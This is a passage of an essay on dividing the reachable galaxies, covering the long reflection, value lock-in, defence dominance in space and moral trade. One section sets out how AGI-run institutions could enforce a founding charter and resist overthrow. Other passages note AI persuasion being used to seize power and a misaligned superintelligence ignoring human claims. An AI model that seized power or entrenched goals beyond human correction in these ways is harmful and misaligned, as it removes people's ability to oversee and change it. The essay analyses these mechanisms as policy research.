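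An endnote to the passage discusses a deal to divide the galaxies among different worldviews. Ord's proposal is therefore compatible with a division, provided it comes after people have found out which of their disagreements argument can resolve. In another of the interviews MichaelA collected, MacAskill considered a similar arrangement in which each of ten billion people would receive an equal share of the universe and could trade afterwards. He thought this would probably turn out fairly well, but worried that if there is a correct moral view, many of the owners might miss it.

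MacAskill describes the conditions for this reflection in *What We Owe the Future*, which *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* quotes at length. The world would be safe from calamity and culturally diverse. People could move fairly freely between societies, because where they choose to live is some evidence of which societies are better. Faster economic growth or higher birth rates would not count as evidence of moral superiority. Rules would prevent any one culture from becoming strong enough to conquer the rest, and would discourage lying and brainwashing, especially by people in power. Humanity would spend many centuries this way before spreading to the stars.

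Ordinary life would continue during the reflection. Ord compares the period to the Renaissance, which took centuries and involved many fields. He thinks people can do important things before they finish reflecting, as long as they are confident enough about the broad direction before each step that could be irreversible. In his comment on Dai's essay, he says the delay concerns radical steps such as building superintelligence or spreading through the galaxy.

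Proposals for how long the reflection should last range from a few years to a million years. Ord suggests centuries in the book and, in the comment, ideally thousands of years. MacAskill has spoken of ten billion people debating for 10,000 years, and elsewhere of a million years. If civilisation lasts a billion years, 10,000 years is the same fraction of its life as seven hours of an eighty-year human life. *For A Deep Reflection* argues that AI could do most of the reflection in a few years. Ord had in mind a period before superintelligence, assisted by safer and narrower tools, so the faster version would involve a risk that his was designed to postpone.

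### Delaying decisions about space

MacAskill's more recent advice, in Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, is more modest: delay large-scale extraction and settlement in space so that humanity keeps its options open. Treaties or precedents set by leading states could achieve this. The rules might ban some uses of space resources outright, require approval from several countries, or take effect once the space economy reaches 1% of the size of Earth's. A clause in a new space law could also require international agreement before anyone travels beyond the solar system or claims to own anything there, and MacAskill thinks its advocates might meet little resistance. He also favours agreements that expire unless the parties renew them.

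Part of his concern is about power on Earth. The Sun emits about a billion times as much energy as reaches Earth, and a country that captured much of that output could outgrow all its rivals without fighting them. Most of the measures he lists would delay settlement or claims, and some would let governments negotiate shares in the meantime.

But his open questions, which he says he has no good answers to, also show why it is hard to divide the galaxies well today. He asks whether everyone should get an equal share and, if so, what to do about future generations, past generations, digital people, and people who don't care about owning distant stars. He also asks whether owners may create beings that suffer terribly, how much to leave as nature reserves, and how much to govern collectively.

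Digital minds are an especially difficult case. Suppose a treaty gives equal shares to eight billion humans and 72 billion digital minds. The humans would own a tenth of the galaxies. They would own all of them if the treaty left digital minds out. Leaving digital minds out might be as serious a wrong as leaving enslaved people out of a division in 1700. But if they are included, most of the universe could go to whichever company runs the most copies on the day of the count, which would be a disaster if digital minds turn out to have no moral standing.

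MacAskill thinks the world probably won't choose to delay, and he expects decision-makers to have only a few years between realising that settlement is near and seeing it happen. He therefore wants people to start publicly discussing alternatives to "finders keepers" now, so that negotiators have a better starting point.

### Would reflection need a world government?

In *Long Reflection Is Crazy Bad Idea* (2021), the economist Robin Hanson argues that the long reflection would be oppressive and could become permanent. Within a few decades, many small, related choices add up to changes that are extremely hard to reverse. Preventing all such changes for centuries would take far stronger coordination than preventing nuclear war or pandemics, and Hanson thinks it would amount to a world government. Living under it would also change people's values, as they got used to a static world of discussion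 and came to see it as ideal. If ending the period required a strong consensus, a small group could block the end forever.

Ord replies that Hanson is attacking a proposal that neither he nor MacAskill has made, because they would restrict only radical technologies and choices. Ord also warned in *The Precipice* that a world government could bring global totalitarianism or lock in bad values, and he preferred the smallest sufficient set of binding international rules. Hanson accepts that it might be possible to slow change in a few areas for a limited time before especially important decisions. Postponing the division of the galaxies seems to be such a case, since it restricts one kind of agreement and leaves almost everything else alone. Stopping launches would be harder, because someone would need the power to prevent any state or company from leaving.

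Hanson's worry about a permanent veto is harder to dismiss, and it also applies to a narrow pause. Governments could agree that the pause ends on a set date unless they renew it, which would take the veto away from those who want to wait forever. But the same rule would let a single government that was confident of winning a race refuse to renew the pause and start the race.

Felix Stocker (2020), in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, doubts that humanity could reach the point where a long reflection could begin. As Hanson quotes him, Stocker asks whether anyone could remove the risks of extinction without making momentous and irreversible decisions. Stopping people from pursuing their own interests might require authoritarian institutions. Stocker also doubts that philosophers could solve ethics in isolation, and asks why a society that had managed 10,000 years of collective philosophy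 would want to stop.

If rivalry over space helps make the world unsafe, reaching security may require a treaty dividing the galaxies. That irreversible decision would then have to come before the reflection meant to inform it. Ord concedes that removing every danger first and reflecting afterwards is a simplification, but he still thinks it makes sense to deal with immediate dangers before reflecting.

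*The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* argues that war, trade and competition reward people who understand the world, and that without such pressure the ideas that spread would be those best at exploiting human psychology. By its own account, the essay criticises one possible interpretation of the long reflection, in which growth is severely limited. A pause that applied only to other galaxies would leave science and business on Earth as competitive as before.

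### If there are no moral facts

Williams addresses his argument to moral realists, who believe that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. Someone who rejects realism may wonder what it would mean for reflection to improve values rather than just change them. The usual answer is that people can fall short of their own standards. MacAskill suggests that antirealists can replace the idea of the correct moral view with the preferences they would have after an ideal process of reflection. *For A Deep Reflection* compares this to beauty. Someone who thinks beauty is subjective would still plan carefully before trying to make the universe as beautiful as possible.

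This answer gives each person a reason to reflect, but a weaker reason to wait for everyone else. Other people's reflection may discover something true for all if there are moral facts, but otherwise it may only lead them towards values that one dislikes. A self-described antirealist commenting on Dai's essay says that society's process might not be one they would choose or lead to outcomes they would value. Such a person might prefer to receive a share now and think about how to use it afterwards. One can therefore value reflection without being a realist, but the case for delaying a division until humanity has reflected together is stronger if realism is true.

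### Who gains power during the wait

Waiting also changes who will be in charge afterwards. *Notes on the Possibility of Moral Progress* warns that a long reflection would give amoral actors more time to seize power. Lukas Gloor, whom MichaelA quotes, thinks a careful and well-meaning reflection is only one possible outcome and perhaps not the most likely. He expects most future suffering to come from events that accidentally pass a point of no return before compassionate people have any control.

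Even a small risk of capture adds up over the periods of reflection that philosophers have proposed. If some group has a one in 10,000 chance of taking over each year, the chance of a takeover within 10,000 years is about 63%. The annual risk would have to be about one in 95,000 for a 90% chance of getting through 10,000 years without one. A twenty-year reflection would have the same 90% chance with an annual risk of one in 190.

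The short version that relies on AI looks better on these figures, but it creates a new way to seize power. MacAskill warns that AI may become extremely persuasive and give power to whoever first uses it to persuade people. A company or government that controlled the AI advisers everyone consulted could influence what the reflection concludes without openly taking power.

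## Whether an allotment fixes its holder's values

The two sides' first real disagreement is over whether owning a galaxy leaves its holder free to change her mind. If it does, someone who accepts a galaxy now and reflects later may lose nothing from an early division. If ownership hardens her views, or binds her to the ones she held when she signed, the objection to dividing early is much stronger.

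### Owners, values and uses

An allotment might fix who holds a galaxy, what the holder values, or what happens there. Any one of these can stay the same while the other two change. Suppose a religious believer receives a galaxy and fills it with temples.

| What happens next | Holder | Values | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| She loses her faith and replaces the temples with a nature reserve | Same | Changed | Changed |
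| She sells the galaxy to a fellow believer, who replaces the temples with schools | Changed | Same | Changed |
| Her unbelieving heirs inherit it under a deed that obliges them to keep the temples | Changed | Changed | Same |

An unconditional bequest does not fix the heirs' values or how they use what they inherit. Children often disagree with their parents and can do what they like with the house. Value lock-in concerns only what the holder values, and a treaty that only names the owners does not fix that.

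Without intervention, values would probably not last long on the timescale of galaxies. Light takes 2.5 million years to reach Andromeda, the nearest large galaxy. To have a 90% chance of keeping the same values for even one million years, a holder would need the chance of change in any given year to be below about one in 9.5 million. A church that revised its central doctrines once every thousand years would be remarkably steady by historical standards, but its rate of change would still be almost ten thousand times too high. The worry about lock-in therefore depends on new technology that could make minds or institutions far more stable than any have been. MacAskill surveys candidate technologies in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*.

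### Holding a galaxy against attackers

The case for defence dominance in space is based on physics. Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours describes an analysis by the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who imagines war between two neighbouring galaxies. Each galaxy is home to a civilisation that has nothing left to invent and uses the energy of all its stars. The attacker could fire enormous lasers, which give no warning because nothing travels faster than light. But the attacker sees its targets as they were 2.5 million years ago, and the beam takes another 2.5 million years to arrive. The beam could hit stars and planets, whose orbits are predictable, but would almost certainly miss habitats that change course at random.

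Projectiles could steer towards such habitats, but at 90% of light speed they would give the defender up to 250,000 years' warning. The defender would only need to push them slightly off course, which takes far less energy than launching them did. An invasion fleet would do even worse. Millidge, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026), points out that the ships would have to carry fuel for braking, and more fuel to accelerate that fuel. While they slowed down, perhaps for thousands of years, their exhaust would point at the defender and give the attack away.

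This argument applies to old, scattered civilisations that have prepared for war. Wiblin stresses that humanity is not like that, and a young colony around a single star would not be either. The claimants will all be living in one solar system, within easy range of one another, when they sign a treaty. Defence dominance can therefore protect an allotment only after its owner has arrived and built up strength. Until then, its safety depends on the treaty. On Earth, too, defensive advantages such as castles and trenches lasted only until attackers found ways to overcome them. MacAskill thinks space could be different if the advantage still holds once there are no more weapons to invent.

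Even permanent defence dominance would fix only who holds an allotment, not what the holder values. It would end conquest, which has been a major cause of change in human history, but owners could still change their values, and they would be protected from former allies who wanted to punish them for doing so. For example, a church on Earth could do nothing if colonists it had sent to a galaxy a hundred million light years away lost their faith.

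Without a division, defence dominance would still exist and would protect whoever won the race. A treaty changes how many owners are protected, and it may also weaken natural selection as a source of change. A reader commenting on Forethought's summary of the paper doubts that the future would settle down at all, because immortal rulers and institutions with conflicting values might keep competing and so undergo natural selection as living things do. Strong defences would prevent much of this competition after settlement. During settlement, selection would favour whoever expanded fastest, unless a treaty had already assigned the galaxies. A division would then preserve values that a race might have eliminated. Some of those values would be bad, but there is little reason to expect selection for speed to favour good ones.

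### Owners who never die and successors made to agree

Death has always limited how long one person can impose their values. MacAskill asks readers to imagine that Stalin had been able to copy his mind in the 1950s and fill the Politburo, the police and the army with the copies. Medicine that stopped ageing could have a similar but milder effect.

The historical evidence on how much death matters is mixed. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) cites the economist Bryan Caplan's argument that the death of leaders was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. It also cites an analysis by Anders Sandberg in which ending ageing would have kept the average dictator in power for only four more years, presumably because most dictators fall for other reasons. Few of those reasons would apply to the owner of a well-defended galaxy. Dividing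 the universe would not lengthen anyone's life, but by making ownership secure it would make a long life matter more. Even so, an owner who never died could still change their values, as people do within an ordinary lifetime, and nobody knows how far those values would shift over eighty thousand years.

Owners could also choose their successors' values. MacAskill expects most future beings to be AIs whose makers decide what they want, and he thinks parents may one day choose their children's preferences too. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science advances because older scientists die and younger ones with better ideas replace them. If moral progress works in a similar way, designed successors would end it. A ruler whose subjects all sincerely agreed with him would also have no need for secret police to suppress dissent.

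An owner who populates an empty galaxy could create beings designed to agree with it, and so would never have to persuade anyone. The winner of a race could do the same everywhere, so division does not cause this, but it does give empty territory to owners who may have no neighbours to object. Whether owners may create such beings is therefore one of the most important questions a treaty could settle, and it concerns how a galaxy is used more than who owns it.

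Finally, people may become able to edit their own beliefs and desires. A zealot could make himself so certain of his religion that no evidence could change his mind. A party member might prove her loyalty by making it irrevocable. MacAskill thinks the practice might spread beyond extremists, since communities could press their members to adopt a permanent horror of views the community finds unacceptable. Someone could also give himself a desire to obey a certain teacher and a desire to keep that desire, so that he would not want to undo the edit. People could do all this without an allotment of galaxies. A treaty would give them a further motive only if someone's share depended on staying loyal to particular beliefs.

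### Machines that enforce a founding charter

The most powerful of these mechanisms is an institution run by artificial general intelligence (AGI), which here means AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a human. Finnveden and colleagues argue that such an institution could pursue almost any set of goals for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. Its founders would proceed roughly as follows:

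1. They store the charter in minds as well as in words. A text cannot answer questions that its writers never considered, but a preserved AI, or a digital copy of a human brain, could judge new cases as the founders would have. Copies in many places, regularly checked against one another, would survive both small errors and local disasters.
2. They build AI systems that want to carry out the charter, and give these systems every job on which the institution's survival depends. No strike or mutiny by humans could then bring it down.
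3. They guard against drift, since a system that keeps learning might gradually change its goals. They often return working systems to an earlier, tested state, and have copies that have learned less supervise those that have learned more. For a hard case, they start several fresh copies of the original judge, present the facts to each in a different order, and let the copies argue it out.
4. They prevent anyone from overthrowing the institution, by watching for weapons of mass destruction, rival armies and unauthorised departures into space.

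MacAskill compares the result to a Supreme Court that could ask the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton what the American constitution requires.

Finnveden and colleagues consider the first and last steps solid and are less sure of the two in between. They think it more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years, unless aliens interfered. Their claim is about what is possible, and they accept that almost nobody might choose to build an institution whose goals they could never change. Holden Karnofsky had argued that this century could shape the very long run, but he named lock-in as one of the weakest points in his case in Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"*. At the time, the support for it consisted largely of informal notes by Riedel. *AGI and Lock-in* fills much of that gap, but no one has tested any of these methods over even a century.

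The argument also assumes an institution with unchallenged military and economic power. A claimant with one share among thousands has no such power on Earth, but it could gain that power inside its own galaxy if outsiders couldn't attack and every machine there obeyed the charter. Division combined with defence dominance might therefore produce many small institutions, each unchallengeable in its own galaxy.

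Such an institution might have to restrict its own thinking to stay stable. If some argument regularly led its AIs to doubt the charter, it could keep them from hearing that argument, or in the extreme case stop all progress in philosophy. Finnveden and colleagues add that if moral inquiry leads everyone towards similar conclusions, only institutions that refused to inquire could stay fixed on other values. The same methods could also preserve a process for changing values. A charter could protect an institution against every kind of change except those that come from voting or moral argument.

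Anyone who won a race could use this technology to govern the entire reachable universe. But a durable division would also require some of it, so a division contributes more to this mechanism than to any other. MacAskill describes two countries that build all their military and police AIs to uphold a treaty and let each other verify this. The watchman AIs that Forethought proposes for departing probes would do a similar job far from Earth, and Forethought calls them a lock-in event, though perhaps one close to the minimum needed to avoid catastrophe. A system that enforces ownership doesn't have to enforce beliefs, but once it exists, adding a clause about what each galaxy is for would be easy, and claimants with strong convictions will want one.

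### How a short hold on power can grow

A ruler doesn't need finished versions of any of these technologies to start. MacAskill imagines a world government whose leaders can ensure they stay in power for ten years. They use the ten years to secure another twenty, and the twenty to secure another forty. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity", because the leaders extend their hold on power faster than it runs out. After 20 such periods, each twice as long as the last, the leaders or their successors would have ruled for more than ten million years.

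Whether this works depends on how the risk changes from one period to the next. If each period carries a 5% chance of losing power, the chance of keeping it through all 20 periods is about 36%. If the risk starts at 5% and halves each time, the chance is about 90%. So rulers have to make each successive period safer as well as longer, which better surveillance and machines that obey them more reliably might allow. MacAskill thinks they would usually want to try, because power helps with almost any goal, and giving it up might let somebody terrible take over.

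The same process can fix values gradually. *AGI and Lock-in* describes a group that first makes its society stable and then reflects for centuries, growing more confident in its conclusions until it is very unlikely to change course. There may be no single moment at which its values become fixed. A successful long reflection could look like this too, so a narrowing of values does not always mean that something has gone wrong.

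If the universe is divided early, even a temporary guarantee of shares could have lasting effects. A treaty that protected shares for fifty years would give every holder fifty years to prepare for the next negotiation. The winner of a race to claim territory could also prepare, and no other holder would be strong enough to stop it.

### Persons, states and creeds

How far a division entrenches values also depends on who receives the shares. A person can change her mind, and if her title is unconditional, she keeps her share when she does. The danger for her is isolation. MacAskill says that dictators feel no pressure to justify their views and need never hear an opposing argument. Someone living among billions of beings designed to agree with her would be in much the same position, although the average person is probably less cruel than the sort of person who becomes a dictator. If billions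 of people received shares, probably only some of them would stop reconsidering their values.

If a state holds the allotment, whether its values stay fixed depends largely on its procedures. Democracies can change course by holding elections and amending their constitutions. Autocracies have often changed because a leader died, an army mutinied or a foreign power invaded, and advanced AI could remove all of these causes. Finnveden and colleagues point out that a government could make revolution impossible and still let its citizens change the system by voting. The values governing such a government's share would remain fairly open to change, while an autocracy with immortal leaders and obedient machines might keep its share under one outlook forever.

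A group defined by a creed is in a harder position, because changing the creed may mean losing the claim. In 1900, for example, most of the Free Church of Scotland voted to unite with another church. A small minority refused and sued, and in 1904 the House of Lords awarded it the whole church's property because the majority had departed from the founding principles. The minority was far too small to use all the buildings, so in 1905 Parliament passed a law to divide them more sensibly. If loyal machines had been enforcing the church's founding terms in a distant galaxy, no Parliament would have been there to intervene.

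Dividing the universe can make values harder to change if a holder's title depends on keeping them. Suppose a treaty grants a movement a thousand galaxies for as long as it upholds its present doctrine. A leader who comes to doubt the doctrine has a strong reason to keep quiet, because saying so could lose the movement its galaxies. Rivals within the movement have a reason to accuse one another of heresy. Members who fear that later generations will weaken have a reason to design their successors, or edit themselves, so that they can't abandon the doctrine.

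Values would therefore be most entrenched if the universe were divided among creeds and holders kept their shares only while they held the creed, and least entrenched if individuals or well-functioning democracies received unconditional shares. This is a problem for the argument that a division insures against moral error, because the most direct insurance would be to give each moral view its own share. A treaty could avoid part of the problem by using people's moral views to set the size of the first shares, then letting recipients keep their galaxies even if their views changed.

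The type of first owner may matter less than what owners are allowed to sign away. If a million people could pool their galaxies under an irrevocable charter, creeds would soon own some of the galaxies first allotted to individuals. A creed whose charter let its members rewrite the doctrine by majority vote would be closer to a democracy than to the Free Church.

### Whether today's claims would bind anyone

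The discussion so far assumes that allotments written in this era would still have some force later. Some people are already planning on it. The investor Leopold Aschenbrenner, for example, reportedly said he was saving money to buy entire galaxies (Landymore 2026, *Least Delusional AI Investor Said He's Saving Money to Buy Entire Galaxies*).

Sceptics find it absurd to expect these claims to hold. They argue that property always rests on somebody's power to defend it, and superintelligent AI would be more powerful than any court or army. The Spanish took the Aztecs' gold because they had stronger weapons. An AI that didn't share human goals would have no reason to give up the universe to the owners listed in a government database. Even if it respected contracts, it could probably talk people into signing bad ones. An AI that cared about everyone might not honour the claims either, since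 it would have no reason to preserve the distribution of wealth that existed when it was built. Many AIs might agree to respect one another's property, but the agreement wouldn't necessarily include humans.

Scott Alexander, who helped to write *AI 2040*, accepts much of this, including that property rights may not survive and that nobody will own anything if AI turns against human interests. He argues that their survival is one of many possible outcomes. Today's companies try to train AI to follow a published set of rules, as a good employee would, including a rule to obey the law. If this approach continued to work, officials would ask a loyal superintelligence how to govern, and the new order would develop from the existing one. Money could keep its value, partly because the people in charge would be rich and partly because nobody would have time to organise a revolution.

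Critics of Alexander's picture answer that power would then belong to whoever writes the AI's instructions, and that these people might divide the galaxies among themselves and ignore shareholders. This is a good objection to buying AI shares in the hope of owning a galaxy. It is a weaker objection to a treaty between governments that jointly control the most powerful AI systems, because those governments would write the instructions. But the treaty would be worthless if they lost control of the AI.

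The AI researcher Thomas Kwa estimates that if titles did hold, a galaxy would cost at most $25,000, meaning that $25,000 invested now would grow into enough to buy one. He assumes that the 20 billion reachable galaxies are together worth as much as all the assets in the world, about $500 trillion. At that price, the average person, who has wealth of about $60,000, could afford more than two.

Kwa's lower limit is $250 per galaxy, a price at which all the galaxies together would sell for 1% of the world's assets. He thinks that if they went for less, whoever held power a thousand years later would call the auction unfair and reverse the sales or shoot down the buyers' probes. He offers these numbers as a loosely held guess, assuming that most people can invest at the average rate of return. But the reasoning behind the lower limit applies to any division. A title lasts only while those who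 could cancel it accept it, and people who got almost nothing, or their descendants, won't accept it.

A treaty that later generations can ignore will not lock in anybody's values, but it may not stop a race either. Suppose two equally strong powers agree to split the galaxies equally, and each thinks the treaty has a 90% chance of lasting. If it collapses, a power that has secretly prepared to launch takes everything from one that has not, and if both have prepared, their odds are even. A power that expects its rival to prepare would get, on average, 45% of the galaxies if it does nothing (a 90% chance of half) and 50% if it prepares too. It would therefore give up as much as a tenth of its holdings to prepare. Even with a 99% chance that the treaty lasts, it would give up a hundredth, and building launchers would take only a tiny fraction of the resources in a billion galaxies.

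Diminishing returns make this problem worse, even though they make it easier for the two powers to reach an agreement. In Forethought's example, values are logarithmic and the loser of a race ends up with one unit out of 10,000. A power with these values would give up as much as 37% of its holdings to be ready for the collapse of a treaty with a 90% chance of lasting, because being caught unprepared would be so disastrous.

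A treaty can stop a race only if the claimants are almost certain that it will outlast the temptation to break it, and a treaty that firm will fix ownership of the galaxies for a long time. If the treaty is weaker, the winner of the race will own the galaxies and can use designed successors and incorruptible machines to fix its own values everywhere. But the claimants need certainty only about who owns what and about the ban on seizing it. A power that is sure of keeping its own galaxies is no safer if the treaty also forbids its neighbours to change their values.

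## Whether later reflection and trade could correct a bad first division

If a treaty fixes only who owns each galaxy, owners can still improve a bad division by changing their minds about what to do with their galaxies or by trading with one another. Defenders of early division rely on both. If further thought led every owner to the same sound values, it would hardly matter who had received what. Even if it didn't, trade might still move galaxies to the people who care most about having them.

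### Would the owners come to agree?

In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, Moorhouse and MacAskill ask whether most people with power will eventually understand what makes a future good and want to bring it about. They call this WAM-convergence, for widespread, accurate and motivational. It requires people who want to do whatever is best, even if that is something they had never considered. Someone who only wants to help the poor would keep doing so even after learning that another cause mattered more.

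A surprising number of people who read drafts of Moorhouse and MacAskill's essay thought that even a global dictator would have a good chance of reaching the right moral views. Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that most people would, even in reasonably good conditions, where well-meaning people can act on their conclusions without early lock-in or a similar obstacle stopping them.

People with very different outlooks agree that health, wealth and freedom are good, but these help with almost any goal, so the agreement may not last once technology lets people pursue their final goals directly. For example, someone who thinks wellbeing consists of pleasure and someone who thinks it consists of getting what one wants both favour better medicine. With enough technology, the first might create minds in uniform bliss with hardly any desires, and the second would see little value in them. Moorhouse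 and MacAskill compare people who reflect to walkers who set out from the same spot in slightly different directions. The walkers are still close together after ten metres but far apart after a hundred miles.

Some present agreement also comes from pressure. After a long campaign by the American government, the Mormon Church's president reported a revelation in 1890 and the church gave up polygamy. Most Mormons now disapprove of it. An owner whose nearest neighbours live two million light years away would feel no such pressure. Past moral progress also depended heavily on wronged groups protesting on their own behalf. Such protest wouldn't protect chickens, which can't do it, or digital minds designed to enjoy servitude, which wouldn't want to.

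Superintelligent advisers could correct owners' factual and logical errors, which would settle some moral disputes. But politicians usually choose advisers who share their outlook, and ask them how to act on it rather than whether it is wrong. Great wealth may not make owners more altruistic either. Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of what their fortunes would earn at a 5% return. They take this as weak evidence that people would not spend a much larger fraction of their wealth on altruism even if they were vastly richer.

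These are good reasons to doubt that owners would agree on the best use of a galaxy, but weaker reasons to doubt that they would correct gross errors. People could all come to reject slavery or factory farming and still disagree about what an ideal civilisation looks like. How much this disagreement matters depends on whether nearly all possible value lies in a narrow range of futures, as Moorhouse and MacAskill believe.

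### With moral facts and without them

If there are moral facts, people who reason well have something to converge on. But the truth might strike most of them as strange, and they might not want to act on it. Some philosophers think that believing an act is wrong always gives a person some motive to avoid it. If so, an owner who suspects that morality would require her to give up her plans has a reason not to look into the question. Other philosophers think a person can sincerely believe an act is wrong and feel no reluctance to do it. If they are right, every owner might learn the truth and carry on as before, much as people today accept that they ought to give more to charity but don't.

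If there are no moral facts, the standard for each person might be whatever she would want after ideal reflection. This would narrow the gap between what is right by her standard and what she is motivated to do, but it would also weaken the reason to expect people to agree. People start from different intuitions and differ about how to reflect, including how much to trust those intuitions, how much to value a simple theory, and how far they are willing to move from their original views.

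Moorhouse and MacAskill illustrate the problem with two people who both become classical utilitarians, who want the greatest total of happiness minus suffering. The two still have to agree on which experiences are best and which physical structures produce them most efficiently. Technology might make possible a vast range of experiences that no human has had, and the preferences humans happen to share give almost no guidance about which to choose. The two utilitarians could therefore fill their galaxies with quite different things, and each could regard the other's galaxies as mostly wasted.

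### How disagreement affects the case for waiting

If reflection would not bring people to agree, delaying the division would help less than its supporters hope. After a century of reflection, the claimants would be better informed but might disagree more than they did at the start. The first division would also matter more, because what eventually happens in each galaxy would depend on who received it.

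Complete convergence would also weaken the case for waiting, because owners who stayed free to think could reach the truth as easily after a division as before it. Waiting therefore helps most between these extremes, when reflection would lead some people to much better views but would not change the minds of many of the first owners.

Moorhouse and MacAskill think a very good future is most likely to come from this middle ground, where a minority, possibly as small as one person in a million, reaches the right view and bargains with everyone else. This favours spreading ownership widely. If one person in a million would reach the right view and eight billion people own galaxies, about 8,000 owners will reach it. If ten people own everything and are no more likely than average to reach the right view, the chance that any of them will is about one in 100,000. Partly because of such arguments,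 MacAskill raised his estimate of how good the future will be, if humanity survives, from under 1% of the best possible to between 5% and 10%.

### How moral trade works

In *Moral Trade*, Ord (2015) defines moral trade as trade made possible by differences in the parties' moral views. In his example, Victoria is a vegetarian who cares mainly about animals. Her friend Paul gives a tenth of his income to help people in poor countries, and eats meat because it is a bit more convenient. They agree that Paul will give up meat for as long as Victoria gives 1% of her income to fight poverty. Neither has persuaded the other, but both think the agreement has made the world better.

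Suppose a treaty gives Anna and Ben ten nearby star systems and two distant galaxies each. Anna wants a long, pleasant life close to her family. She has no plans for her galaxies and would swap both for one more nearby system. Ben wants there to be as many happy people as possible and doesn't mind where they live. If each galaxy contains a hundred billion stars, he could give up all ten of his nearby systems for Anna's galaxies and still almost double his holdings. Both would therefore accept a trade of anywhere from one to ten of Ben's systems for Anna's two galaxies. If Ben gives up one, Anna ends up with eleven nearby systems, and Ben with nine nearby systems and four galaxies. Ord would call this a mixed moral trade, because Ben gains by his moral view while Anna gets more of what she wants for herself.

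The price depends on how many people like Ben are bidding. If there are few, most distant galaxies will sell for very little. Selling them at such prices looks like an excellent way to repair a division that gave galaxies to people with no good use for them.

But an early sale can prevent later reflection from correcting the division. If Anna comes to share Ben's values fifty years later, she will have one extra star system to devote to them instead of two galaxies, and Ben will have no reason to sell the galaxies back at the old price. *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on permanent inequality* objects to people permanently buying up others' galaxies in this way, which is one reason a treaty might limit sales. From an impartial point of view, the loss is small if Ben uses the galaxies as Anna would have wanted, but large if the buyer wanted them for monuments to himself.

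### A cosmos arranged in layers

The essay *Stratified Utopia*, from October 2025, applies the bargain between Anna and Ben at the largest possible scale. It distinguishes "mundane" values, such as raising children and being admired by friends, from "exotic" ones, such as maximising total wellbeing. Mundane values concern particular people and places, and modest resources are enough to satisfy them. More resources always help to fulfil exotic values, wherever those resources are. So the region around Earth could remain a familiar human world, without extreme poverty or factory farming, while life further out became steadily stranger. People there might live for centuries or exist only in simulations, and the most distant galaxies might contain nothing that a human would recognise as a mind.

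In the essay's example of how both sides could gain, each side values all of its preferred region at 100 and all of the other region at 1. If they split both regions equally, each side gets 50 + 0.5 = 50.5. If the side that prefers the nearby region takes all of it and the other side takes everything distant, each gets 100. The author is somewhat uncomfortable calling this fair when one side receives 99% of the stars, but argues that what matters is how much the resources are worth to their owners.

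The author gives rough probabilities for four premises on which this future depends:

1. Resources go to whoever values them most (75%).
2. Mundane and exotic values have comparable influence when people allocate the resources (50%).
3. The two still favour different resources at that point (45%).
4. The arrangement lasts (30%).

Multiplying these probabilities gives 0.75 × 0.5 × 0.45 × 0.3, or about 5%, which the author considers reasonable but could easily revise. The weakest premise, at 30%, is that the arrangement would last, and it is also the one a treaty could strengthen most. If a treaty raised it to 90% and changed nothing else, the result would triple to about 15%. The 5% is also only the chance that all four premises hold, and trade could improve a bad division even if some of them fail.

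One reader replied that the author seemed to have started with an attractive future and worked backwards to the arguments, and the author accepted this as fair criticism. The reader also expected a real war over values to end with one winner taking everything, and pointed out that some people's utopias are intolerable to others. For example, one person may see wild nature as full of suffering, while another may see life managed by AI as torture.

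The author answered that the people most troubled by suffering in nature usually care about its total amount, so they would care far more about distant galaxies than about Earth. That helps when the dispute is over where to use one's influence, but not when each side wants to prevent what the other does in its own region, because people who oppose suffering everywhere would still object to it far away. The author also conceded that contested holy places are a problem. Some people would mourn if a Third Temple never stood on the Temple Mount in Jerusalem, and others would mourn if anyone destroyed the Al-Aqsa Mosque to build it.

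### When owners want the same resources

Trade between Anna and Ben works because they want different things. Two owners who both want as many galaxies as possible have much less to offer each other. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe Annie and Bob, who both think worship is supremely important but worship different gods, and Claudia, who cares mostly about the environment. Annie and Bob would each probably gain more by trading with Claudia than with each other, even though the two of them seem to have similar values, because no temple can honour both gods to their satisfaction.

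Growing wealth could make such conflicts more common. A person who wants a comfortable home today may, once she has one, start to want to own galaxies for their own sake. Altruists could therefore buy distant galaxies for less if they traded early. But an early trade would come before most of the reflection through which altruists could learn what to do with the galaxies and sellers could learn whether they want to keep them.

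Some owners with similar wants can still gain because their projects use different materials. Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, gives the example of one faction that needs planets rich in iron and another that needs starlight. Others might find a use of resources that satisfies both owners, such as a society whose members are blissful and wise. The gains are limited, however. Two owners with one galaxy each can at most double what they have, even if they find a way to use both galaxies that is almost perfect by both their standards (Forethought, *Moral public goods are a big deal*, 2026).

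Far larger gains are possible if many owners share a value that each holds only weakly. Forethought imagines a million people who own a galaxy each. Suppose each owner can fill her galaxy either with simulations of herself, which are worth 1,000 to her and nothing to anyone else, or with happy civilisations, which are worth 1 to every owner. If the owners act separately, they all choose the simulations and get 1,000 each, whereas they would get 1,000,000 each if they all agreed to create happy civilisations.

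But each owner would prefer the others to keep this agreement while she broke it. She would then get 999,999 from their galaxies and 1,000 from her own, or 1,000,999 in total. If everyone reasons this way, they all end up with 1,000 again. Governments on Earth deal with this problem through taxes. Forethought finds it surprisingly hard to solve by voluntary contract, even with superintelligent help. It recommends spreading power widely but keeping some authority that can collect contributions. A treaty that made every owner fully sovereign would rule out such an authority. An agreement to contribute also improves the world only if the shared value is good, since a million owners could just as easily agree on something worthless.

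### Threats

An owner can also gain by threatening to do something terrible. Suppose Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't. Alice can threaten to breed and torture animals across her galaxy unless Bob gives her one of his. If he agrees, she gets a galaxy to use for purposes he thinks worthless, but if he refuses and she carries out the threat, the result is even worse. People with good values may be less willing to make threats themselves, so they could lose most of what they own this way.

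A few such threats, if carried out, could ruin an otherwise good future. If a galaxy of suffering is as bad as 99 galaxies of happiness are good, owners who carry out threats in 1% of galaxies cancel all the good in the other 99%.

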